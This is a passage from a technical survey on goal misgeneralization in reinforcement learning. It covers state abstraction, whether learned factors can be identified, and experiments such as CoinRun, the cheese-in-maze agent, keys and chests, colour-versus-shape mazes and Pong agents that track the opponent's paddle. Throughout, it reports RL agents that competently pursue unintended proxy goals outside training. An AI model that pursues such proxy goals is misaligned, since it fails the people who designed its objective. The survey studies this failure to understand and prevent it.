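| best action and its value | a best action and what it is worth |
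| best action | a best action |

Any abstraction that meets one of these conditions also meets those below it. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also refers to the condition for keeping the model as bisimulation.

If an abstraction keeps the model, the agent can also use it for other rewards. The transitions between groups of merged states don't depend on which state in a group the agent is in. So if a new reward depends only on the group and the action, the groups form a smaller MDP, and the best policy for it is also best in the full one. This no longer holds for the abstractions lower in the table.

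For example, suppose a delivery robot starts in corridor A or corridor B with equal probability, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. In A, the left door leads to a desk, where a delivery earns a reward of 1 immediately. In B, the left door leads to a laboratory, where a delivery earns 2 one step later, which is worth 1 after discounting. The right door ends the task with no reward in either corridor. Going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0 in both corridors, so an abstraction that keeps only optimal values can merge A and B. An abstraction that keeps the model can't merge them, because their immediate rewards and next states differ.

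Now the designers change the reward for deliveries to the laboratory from 2 to -2. The robot should still go left in A, for a reward of 1, but it should go right in B, for a reward of 0, which gives an average of 1/2. A robot that has merged the corridors must follow the same policy in both. Going left earns it 1 in A and loses it 1 in B, and going right earns it nothing in either, so its average is 0 whatever it does, even though merging the corridors did not reduce its reward in training.

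Grouping states only by their best action can cause trouble even with the original reward. Suppose that turning left at a junction earns 2 and leads to room X, while turning right earns nothing and leads to room Y. In both rooms the best action is to go left, which is worth 1 in X and 10 in Y. An agent that merges the rooms gives them a single value, so turning left at the junction always looks better by 2. With a discount factor of γ = 1/2, turning right is actually worth 5 and turning left only 2.5. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* studies how agents can reuse abstractions from earlier tasks, and measures the benefit by how much faster they solve a new task with the earlier information than without it. By that measure, the robot's merged corridors would be worse than having no earlier information, because they would prevent it from reaching the best policy.

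Exact merging is rarely possible, because in many environments no two situations are identical. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, show that the loss stays bounded when the merged states are only similar, for example in their optimal values or their models. An agent that has to learn from merged states faces a further difficulty. In the robot's merged corridor, the average result of going left depends on how much of the data comes from A and how much from B. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, point out that guarantees for learning a model therefore don't automatically combine with guarantees for abstraction.

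Even an abstraction that preserves the model keeps only what is relevant to the training reward. If the reward depends on shape, and colour affects nothing else, the agent can discard colour and still preserve the model. This would help if the designers want squares, because the agent could no longer pursue red things. But if training contains only red squares and blue circles, the data equally support discarding shape and keeping colour.

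### Can an agent recover the true factors?

*Improving Generalization with Approximate Factored Value Functions* notes that complex tasks usually lack an exact factored structure and that, where one exists, it is typically unknown. Its algorithm learns a representation that approximates the original task with a factored one. The resulting factors may be useful for learning even if they differ from the ones people have in mind.

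Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a general obstacle in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose that a set of images shows two balls, one on the left and one on the right. Their heights z₁ and z₂, measured from the average, are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. Now define two other variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

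The variables u and v are also independent, have the same distributions as the heights, and fully determine every image. A model built on them therefore produces the same images with the same frequencies, so you can't tell which pair is the "true" one from any number of images. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent, continuously varying factors, for which there are always infinitely many alternative sets where every new variable mixes all the old ones. Learning from observations alone can't identify the original factors without further assumptions about the model or the data.

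The ambiguity affects goals. Suppose the designers reward an agent for raising the left ball, and the right ball never moves in training. Then u and v both increase exactly when the left ball rises, so either would serve as a single-factor goal. Once the agent can move both balls, it would raise both if it pursued u, but raise the left and lower the right if it pursued v.

Later work on identifiability, the question of when data determine the factors, gets around the theorem by adding information. In the example, there are several ways to do this:

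- **Interventions.** If someone changes the variance of the left ball's height from 1 to 4 and leaves the right ball alone, z₁ and z₂ stay independent, but u and v now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the heights remain independent in both sets of images.
- **Actions.** An action that raises the left ball by 1 changes both u and v by about 0.71. A learner that looks for factors which actions change one at a time will prefer the heights.
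- **Object structure.** Each pixel in the left half of the image depends only on the left ball. In terms of u and v, it depends on both variables, so a preference for pixels that depend on one object's factors also favours the heights.

Each method works only if its assumption fits the world. If a rigid bar joins the balls, for instance, no action can move one without the other, and their common height is a better factor than either ball's height alone. Even with the true factors, an agent can learn the wrong goal if both balls always rise together in training.

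### Lost value and learned goals

A guarantee of near-optimal reward in every state would rule out goal misgeneralization, because that failure requires low reward. But the guarantee from Lu and colleagues depends on a simulator that the agent can set to any state and action. Suppose the designers want the agent to collect squares, and the agent has colour and shape as factors. The factored model can express this reward exactly, so the gap Δᴿ is 0. With the simulator, the agent would try a red circle, receive no reward, and learn to collect squares. If its training contains only red squares and blue circles, "red" fits the data as well as "square" does. Δᴿ is still 0, because it reflects missing and merged factors but not surplus ones, such as colour in this example.

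When the gap is large, the theorem allows for low reward but doesn't predict what behaviour will cause it. For example, Δᴿ is 1/2 for an agent that lacks a factor for shape. With γ = 0.9, the permitted error in its values is 5, which allows a loss of up to 20 × 5 = 100 in reward. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. It therefore can't distinguish an agent that has the wrong goal and skilfully collects every red object from an incapable agent that stands still.

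These theorems bound the value lost under a stated reward, but they don't determine which goal a learner adopts. To do that, a theorem would have to start from the training data and the learner's preferences among the rewards that fit the data, and derive how the learner behaves where those rewards favour different actions. Lippl and Stachenfeld do part of this for kernel models, deriving the value a model gives to an unseen combination from the model's representation and training set. However, their models learn from a fixed training set, whereas a reinforcement learner's choices determine much of its training data.

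## Which feature does the goal attach to when an agent learns from pixels?

In the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, agents learned from pixels and received no ready-made factors. Langosco and colleagues trained them on modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games in which a program generates many different levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. At each step, a convolutional network (a neural network suited to images) turned a picture of 64 by 64 pixels into an action. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The researchers mostly had to study the network's factors indirectly, by changing the game and watching what the agent did.

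### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall, and touching it ended the level. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

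The goal had apparently attached to position or direction instead of the coin. Position was a surplus factor, because "get to the right" fitted every training reward as well as "get the coin" did. But the coin might also have been a missing factor, since a network that never needs to detect the coin may not represent it. The agent would run to the right whether or not it represented the coin.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. They also made the coin invisible, and the average reward hardly changed, so the agent probably collected coins only when it bumped into them on its way. In the original experiment, though, the agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a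 Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), the agent also jumps over a coin in the middle of the level and keeps heading right.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomness strengthened the effect. Shah and colleagues kept the coin in the right-hand fifth of the level but varied its position there, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere. So this kind of network can easily learn a factor for the coin, but these results don't show whether the original agent had one.

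"Run right" is a guess about the learned goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that "go to the tall wall" would also explain the behaviour, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and continued to the right. That rules out a goal of stopping at the wall, but not "keep going until the level ends", since running right had always ended the level in training.

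The agent has two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent went through it. So the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, while the actor kept moving right.

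The actor and critic share convolutional layers and have separate layers on top. They started from the same image features and received the same training, but learned different proxies for the coin. Their separate layers could have built further features, so this isn't a clean test of whether one decomposition can lead to two goals. But it suggests that knowing which features a network extracts may not be enough to tell which one its behaviour will follow.

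### The cheese in the corner

In another of the games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the mouse still went to the corner. Position was again a surplus factor. They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at that corner, varying the region's width from 1 to 16. Wider regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

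This is a surprising contrast with CoinRun, where a little variety was enough. The difference may arise because a mouse can head for the corner first and look for the cheese only when it gets close. As long as the cheese is always somewhere near the corner, the mouse loses very little reward by doing this.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent from this experiment that was trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. "Go to the corner" describes this agent's goal poorly, because it pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

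Whether the mouse went for the cheese was partly predictable. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner and near the fork in the route. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and without it the model's accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent.

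Mini and colleagues also found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice, even after accounting for the number of steps. A mouse that simply wanted to reach the cheese quickly would have no use for this distance, because it can't walk through walls. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, but the evidence is thin. Dropping the straight-line distance reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in the same analysis, its estimated effect was zero in three of the 13 networks and slightly reversed in one.

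The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like a map of the maze. They inspected pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test what these channels did, they replaced the channels' values with ones recorded in a different maze. If the cheese in that maze was in the same place, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases. If it was in a different place, the move changed in 40 per cent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

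The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 values at this stage to a high positive number. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways too.

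The network seems to handle the corner at least partly separately from the cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded how its activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar recording for the corner by opening a path to the extreme top right, and adding that difference made the mouse more drawn to the corner. Both changes still worked when applied together. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner, so neither difference simply controls how strongly the mouse pursues a goal.

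This is the most informative of the early experiments for the choice of factors. The network had a factor for the location of the cheese and used it, yet the mouse still went to the corner in many mazes, so this agent had a surplus factor rather than a missing one. Agents trained with cheese only in the corner square, or only in the top right 2 × 2 squares, didn't pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 region at all. Mini and colleagues left these agents out of the comparison of networks, and the cheese could well be a missing factor in them.

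In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger also found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. Their simple environment allowed some goals, but not others, to be given to the agent as explicit instructions. The agents' choice between goals was often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment act like a hidden instruction that selects a goal. In the maze, the distance between cheese and corner could be such a feature. If so, an agent's factors both supply the candidate goals and determine which one it pursues on a particular occasion.

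In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) replicated the maze experiment without images, giving the agent a 15 × 15 grid of yes-or-no values in several layers. Under standard training, the mouse still learned to go to the corner unless roughly 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing situations, with the cheese somewhere else. Blurred or tiny images therefore can't fully explain why the mouse learns to go to the corner.

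In a second version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the rival goal was "go to the dish". About 1 per cent of distinguishing levels was enough to displace that goal. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore seems to depend on which surplus factor competes with the intended one, although the experiment doesn't show why the corner was harder to displace than the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that 2 per cent was the smallest share of random coins tested in the original CoinRun experiment, so the threshold there could be lower.

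The small rewards at stake help to explain why such thresholds exist. If an agent can earn at most 1 point per level and only 1 per cent of levels separate the two goals, ignoring the cheese lowers its average score by at most 0.01 points. A training process that is only approximately optimal may never correct such a small loss. Longer training helped a little. When 0.1 per cent of levels separated the goals, the mouse gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued beyond 200 million steps, but with even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

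### Keys, partners and villagers

The rival feature can also be a type of object. In the game of keys and chests, an agent picks up keys and uses up one for each chest it opens, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

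The agent had learned a goal largely about keys, although it also visited chests. This goal involves several interacting factors, because the value of another key depends on how many keys the agent already has and how many chests remain. The agent never encountered this interaction in training, since keys were always scarce. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys may also have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

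Collecting spare keys is a fairly mild failure. The discount factor in training was 0.999, so a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of a later reward by only about 5 per cent. Occasionally, though, the agent left the remaining chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The network seems to have merged two factors, treating a key in the maze and a picture of a key in the inventory as the same thing.

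The sphere-visiting agent followed its partner, drawn as a red figure, even when the partner was an "anti-expert". The agent came from research on cultural transmission, or how agents learn by watching others. According to *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), nobody designed this example to show goal misgeneralization.

The partner's route was a surplus factor, since it matched the correct order throughout training. The agent earned nothing for following the partner itself. But the designers also trained it to predict the partner's position relative to its own, which in effect encouraged the network to represent the partner whether or not that helped it earn rewards. The agent could observe its rewards, so it had the information needed for the intended goal, but training put little pressure on it to use that information while the partner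 was always right.

The learned goal could be either "stay with the partner" or "visit the spheres in the order the partner shows". In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode and the agent continued in the order it had seen, which favours the second description. In the test, the partner stayed until the end, so the agent would take the same disastrous route with either goal.

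A final example is VPT, a neural network that plays the video game Minecraft. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that when researchers placed a stationary brown villager under some leaves, VPT attacked it as if it were a tree, and often killed it. In that position, the network apparently merged two factors that people keep separate, being a tree trunk and being a brown object beneath leaves. One could also argue that VPT had the right goal, collecting wood, and mistook the villager for a tree. Definitions of goal misgeneralization that rely on behaviour don't distinguish between these two interpretations.

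### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In the maze and coin experiments above, a visible object competed with a position or with another object that usually accompanied it. Langosco and colleagues also ran a test that separated two properties of a single object, its colour and its shape. They trained a mouse to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then gave it mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The agent seems to have generalised by colour rather than shape, although colour was a surplus factor if the designers wanted it to find lines.

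Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to explain this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. When they ran the original code, they found a problem with the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking completely erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. So the agent often chose the gem when it couldn't see the line. The gem and the training line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

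The researchers therefore made a simpler game. Every maze was 5 × 5 and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, and the episode ended when the agent touched either object. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

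In each test, an agent played the same 1,000 unseen levels. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average to reach an object and an agent moving at random needed 96, so the number of steps showed whether the agent was still competent. When one of the two objects was invisible, an agent accidentally stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the other, so choosing an object 80 per cent of the time counted as a full preference.

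The first 100 agents all learned to find a yellow line, and their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but moved just as efficiently. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

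If the agents were choosing between the familiar colour and the familiar shape, it shouldn't matter much whether the line was red or green. But a computer image has no separate entry for yellow. It consists of three grids of numbers, one for red, one for green and one for blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows:

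| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line | line | line | nothing |
| yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

An agent may learn to find the yellow line through the green channel alone. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem because it can't see the line. An observer would say it prefers colour to shape. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both but goes to the line, which looks exactly like the one from its training. The observer would now say it prefers shape to colour. An agent that relies on the red channel does the opposite in both tests. Neither agent can see a blue line, although this doesn't by itself explain why some agents became less competent.

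The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly distributed across the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe this is why the red line attracted fewer agents than the green one. To check, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more similar. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many showed no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels.

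If this explanation is right, individual agents that rely on the green channel should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents confirmed that the two preferences were linked, though less strongly than the researchers had expected. The first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as about a channel.

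Many of the agents detected the goal through one colour channel, and chance in training determined which one. People had described the original result as a choice between colour and shape because that is how people distinguish lines and gems. The training data contained at least three surplus or intended factors (redness, greenness and shape), and "yellow" need not have been a factor for the agent at all. Someone who concluded from the first test that these agents follow colour would have made the wrong prediction for the green line. Knowing which channel an agent used would have allowed a much better prediction, though in this study the researchers inferred the channels from the same kind of behaviour they wanted to explain.

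All 100 agents had the same network design, reward and kind of training levels, yet they came to rely on different features, so these shared conditions do little to determine which feature an agent uses. The newer maze agents that Brown and Young trained generalise more by shape than by colour, so the preference for colour does not hold for maze agents in general.

Some agents behaved unlike almost all the others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White is visible in all three channels, which leaves more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. One of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Reliance on the blue channel would explain this, because yellow contains no blue, but the researchers didn't establish the cause. Two others showed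 no preference for the white line over a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were visible in only one channel. If a behaviour occurs in one of 512 training runs, a designer who trains a dozen agents has only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it.

One result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains information about the goal. They expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, even though the yellow line looks the same in the red channel as the line from training. The researchers say they can't explain this.

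In another of their tests, some of the same agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80 per cent of the time, which is more often than they would have if they simply couldn't see the other line. They seem to have avoided green and blue, perhaps because they took those colours for walls. Some agents may have avoided yellow lines in the same way because yellow contains green. The goal never contained green in training, so the agents could not have learned from the rewards how to treat a goal that did.

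## Does giving the agent objects instead of pixels lead it to the intended goal?

An agent that learns from pixels can end up with factors nobody intended, such as the green channel of a yellow line. One possible remedy is to give the agent the factors that people use, such as objects and their positions. The most revealing tests of this idea use Atari Pong, in which two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. Researchers score a game as the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores range from −21 to 21.

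The designers want the agent to hit the ball past its opponent. To do that, the agent has to move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive, which a person would do by watching the ball.

### Reading the agent's decisions

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can inspect. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all information must pass through variables that people understand. These agents, called SCoBots, have two such stages in a row:

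1. An extractor turns each image into a list of objects with properties such as type, size, colour, current position and previous position.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these variables. Another algorithm then copies its behaviour into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests.

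In a skiing game, for example, the decision tree steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels to the right. In most of the experiments, the extractor read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so it made almost no mistakes. On all nine games tested, SCoBots did about as well as, or better than, agents that learned from pixels with the same algorithm. In Pong they averaged 17.2, against 16.4 for the pixel agents and −20.7 for random play.

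The second stage matters less for a neural network than for a decision tree. Without the relations, the network performed noticeably worse in only one of the nine games, because it can compute distances itself, while the trees got worse in six. So a list of objects largely fixes the factors a simple tree can use, but a neural network can build further factors from the same list.

Delfosse and colleagues examined a decision tree for Pong. Surprisingly, it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed largely to ignore the ball. They then watched the opponent more closely and found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. They recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6 per cent and a rank correlation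 of 99.5 per cent.

The opponent's paddle tracks the ball closely enough for good play. If the ball's height varies evenly over 156 pixels, a correlation of 99.6 per cent means that a guess based on the opponent's paddle will typically miss that height by about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that kept level with its opponent would return most balls. Winning the point is harder, because only a hit near the paddle's edge sends the ball off steeply, but part of the error is a regular delay that an agent could learn to correct.

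The opponent's height is a surplus factor, because "keep level with the opponent" fits the training reward nearly as well as "meet the ball" does. It is also spurious in the same way as the lamps on the administrator's machines, because the ball's height determines both where the opponent goes and where the agent should go. Giving the agent objects did not discourage the unintended goal and, if anything, made it simpler, since the distance between the paddles was now a ready-made variable.

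It is less clear why the agent relied on this variable instead of the distance from the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide. But their agents received positions from the game's memory instead of the picture, so the flicker may not have affected them.

### Hiding the opponent and deleting it

A decision tree shows only what one copy of an agent does in particular states, so the researchers also changed the game. In one version, the opponent was invisible but played as before. In another, the opponent stood still after returning the ball until the agent hit it back. An agent that watched the ball should have no trouble with either version.

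With the opponent hidden, both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play. This result showed a limitation of importance maps, which are commonly used to explain pixel agents by highlighting the parts of an image that affect a decision. The maps for the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for in a good player, but they couldn't show what the agent used each object for.

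Delfosse and colleagues then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, a step they call pruning. These agents played normal Pong as well as the earlier ones (17.5, compared with 17.2) and also coped with the invisible opponent. They had learned to hit steep shots that are difficult to return wherever the opponent is.

An agent that never receives the opponent's position can't tell the normal game from the one with an invisible opponent, so agents that could play the normal game were certain to succeed at both. The more informative result is that pruning did not worsen their normal play. The reward and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so this is close to an experiment that varies only the factors, although the pruned agents also lacked some other variables, such as colours, and a few redundant actions. Pruning worked because someone had read the tree and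 recognised the opponent as the problem. In a game where a good player has to aim away from the opponent, removing the opponent's position would leave the agent without a factor it needs.

The researchers also found a fix that keeps the opponent in the list. They gave agents an extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height, and report that these agents no longer relied on the opponent. The extra reward also sped up learning. A beginner in Pong wins a point only about once in 2,200 steps, and the added reward made winning shots 2.7 times as frequent. An agent can therefore keep a surplus factor without pursuing it if the reward gives enough information about the intended one.

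### Six ways to show an agent the same game

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, come closest to a controlled comparison of input formats. They used one algorithm, PPO, to train agents on normal Pong with six kinds of input. They trained three agents for each kind and had each agent play ten games. Agents scored a perfect 21 in normal Pong with every kind of input. The table gives the average over the middle half of the results when the opponent stood still or was invisible, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. In the "repeats" column, the game also ignored the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeated its previous action, a standard way to add randomness.

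| Input | What the agent receives | Opponent still | Opponent still, with repeats | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object masks | the image with everything except the objects blacked out | 20.00 (20 to 20) | 12.06 (10 to 15) | 21.00 |
| planes | a separate black-and-white image for each type of object | 12.44 (−1 to 20) | 16.88 (16 to 18) | 21.00 |
| binary masks | a white box for each object | 11.25 (−2 to 20) | 11.56 (5 to 16) | 21.00 |
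| class masks | a box for each object, shaded by type | 8.25 (3 to 14) | 2.62 (−4 to 9) | 21.00 |
| ordinary pixels | the whole image in shades of grey | −4.38 (−11 to 0) | −7.06 (−10 to −4) | not given |
| property list | numbers for each object's position, size and so on | −21.00 (−21 to −21) | −19.25 (−21 to −16) | −20.88 |

Object masks and the property list both divide the screen into objects, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Calling an agent "object-centric" therefore doesn't tell us whether it will follow the ball. The property list did worse than raw pixels, even though it contains the ball's exact position. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning about objects doesn't by itself break the correlation between paddle and ball, and proposes that agents learn causal models of their games instead.

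Blüml and colleagues explain the difference by locality. The masks and planes are images, which a convolutional network processes by first combining nearby pixels. Just before the agent returns the ball, the ball is beside the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen, so the network can easily relate the ball to the agent's paddle. In a list, positions are just numbers, and the opponent's height is no harder to relate to the agent's paddle than the ball's height is. The researchers connect this with earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, who argue that networks come to rely on the features that are easiest to extract, even when other features predict better.

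Locality can't be the whole explanation, because the agents given ordinary pixels also used a convolutional network and still lost. The researchers attribute the improvement to locality and masking together, but Pong's background is already almost empty, so it is a little puzzling that blacking it out should matter so much. Locality also doesn't explain why results for four kinds of masked image, all processed by similar networks, ranged from 8.25 to 20. The property list differed from the other inputs in format, but it also covered two frames of the game instead of four and couldn't go through a convolutional network, so its failure might be due to the factors, the network or the shorter history.

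The order of the formats is also uncertain. The intervals for planes and binary masks span more than 20 points, and with only three trained agents per format, one unusual agent can shift the result a lot. When actions sometimes repeated, planes overtook object masks by almost 5 points. In both tests, though, the property list came last and ordinary pixels second to last.

The learning algorithm can matter almost as much as the format. Blüml and colleagues also tested pixel agents trained with DQN and C51. With the opponent standing still and no repeats, DQN scored 3.44 and C51 scored 18.00, compared with −4.38 for PPO. The 22-point gap between C51 and PPO is nearly as large as the gap between object masks and pixels. With repeats, however, C51 scored only 1.25.

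As the last column of the table shows, agents given any of the four kinds of masked image played perfectly when the opponent was invisible, so they could evidently find the ball without seeing the opponent. Yet agents using three of the four kinds did much worse when the opponent was visible but motionless in an unusual place. They had probably learned to use both objects. They could rely on the ball alone when the opponent was hidden, but a motionless opponent gave them a misleading signal that competed with the ball. A test that hides a suspected factor can therefore miss a dependence that shows up when the factor takes a misleading value.

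### Beyond Pong: easier games, lower scores

The motionless opponent comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 220 variations on over 30 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the variations work by changing values in memory while a game runs. In Pong, for example, the program checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's height with its previous height.

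Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used this collection to compare agents with people. Because a low score in a harder game might only reflect the difficulty, they focused on variations that should be no harder than the original game. To check this, they recruited people online to play 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. The main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The results are probably based on 128, since according to the appendix 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions.

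People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while the scores of agents trained on pixels mostly fell, often by more than half. The comparison somewhat favors people because they always played the variation last, after more practice, whereas the agents had stopped learning. The sample instructions for one game also told players what had changed. In Pong, people improved only from −15.2 to −12.2, with widely overlapping intervals, so the study offers little direct evidence that they found the motionless opponent easier.

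The agents' scores dropped much more. Five of the six kinds of pixel agent scored between 5 and 20 in normal Pong and between −13 and −18 against the motionless opponent. The exception, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. It used both a different algorithm and a more complex network, so the study doesn't show which of them helped. C51 fell to −13, although both Blüml studies took their C51 agents from the same public collection. A single score against the motionless opponent is evidently a poor basis for ranking algorithms.

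Agents that received objects coped well with changes of colour. In a boxing game where the player's figure turned red, the ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1, while the agent with binary masks stayed at 96. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, turning the paddle and ball red cut the pixel agent's score from 391 to 4, while the binary-mask agent's fell only from 259 to 256. As with the deleted opponent, much of this robustness is automatic, because a binary mask shows an object as a white box whatever its colour. The agent with object masks, which keep the objects' appearance, fell from 216 to 99 in the same version of Breakout.

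Agents given objects could still fail when the game's behaviour changed. In Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a ten-lane road as often as it can, and one variation stops all the cars. With the cars stopped, people went from about 18 crossings to 36, while agents with object masks, binary masks or a property list went from more than 30 to none. The agents' input included the right objects and nothing blocked their way, so the objects alone weren't enough to produce sensible behaviour.

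The decision-tree agents from Delfosse and colleagues did better. In Freeway they improved from 30 crossings to 41. Across all the variations, their score relative to human experts fell by about 20 per cent, the smallest drop of any kind of agent, and they lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games in the human study. Perhaps a short series of tests leaves less room for the agent to depend in complicated ways on how the other objects usually move. But these agents often started from lower scores, such as 21 points in Breakout compared with 371 for the agents given planes. Some versions of SCoBots also rely on people to remove irrelevant variables, which could account for part of the advantage.

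The form of an object list affects robustness too. When Derstroff and colleagues gave their agent positions relative to a chosen object, it lost 4 per cent of its score on HackAtari variations. The same network lost 30 per cent when it received screen positions. Relative positions save an agent from relearning the same response at every place on the screen. In Pong, they measure positions from the agent's own paddle, which turns the ball's distance from the paddle into a single factor the agent needs. But this also turns the opponent's distance into a single factor, so it doesn't favour the ball over the opponent.

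### A wrong goal or a wrong estimate?

One could object that the Pong agents have the right goal and merely misjudge where the ball is. The HackAtari study describes them this way, saying they use the opponent's paddle "to estimate" the ball's height. On that reading, the agent is like a driver trying to reach the station with an out-of-date map.

If an agent takes all its information from the opponent's paddle, its behaviour alone can't show which goal it has learned. Suppose one agent tries to stay level with the opponent, and another tries to meet the ball but always assumes the ball is level with the opponent. They would make the same moves in every possible game. The same problem arose with the Minecraft agent that attacked a villager.

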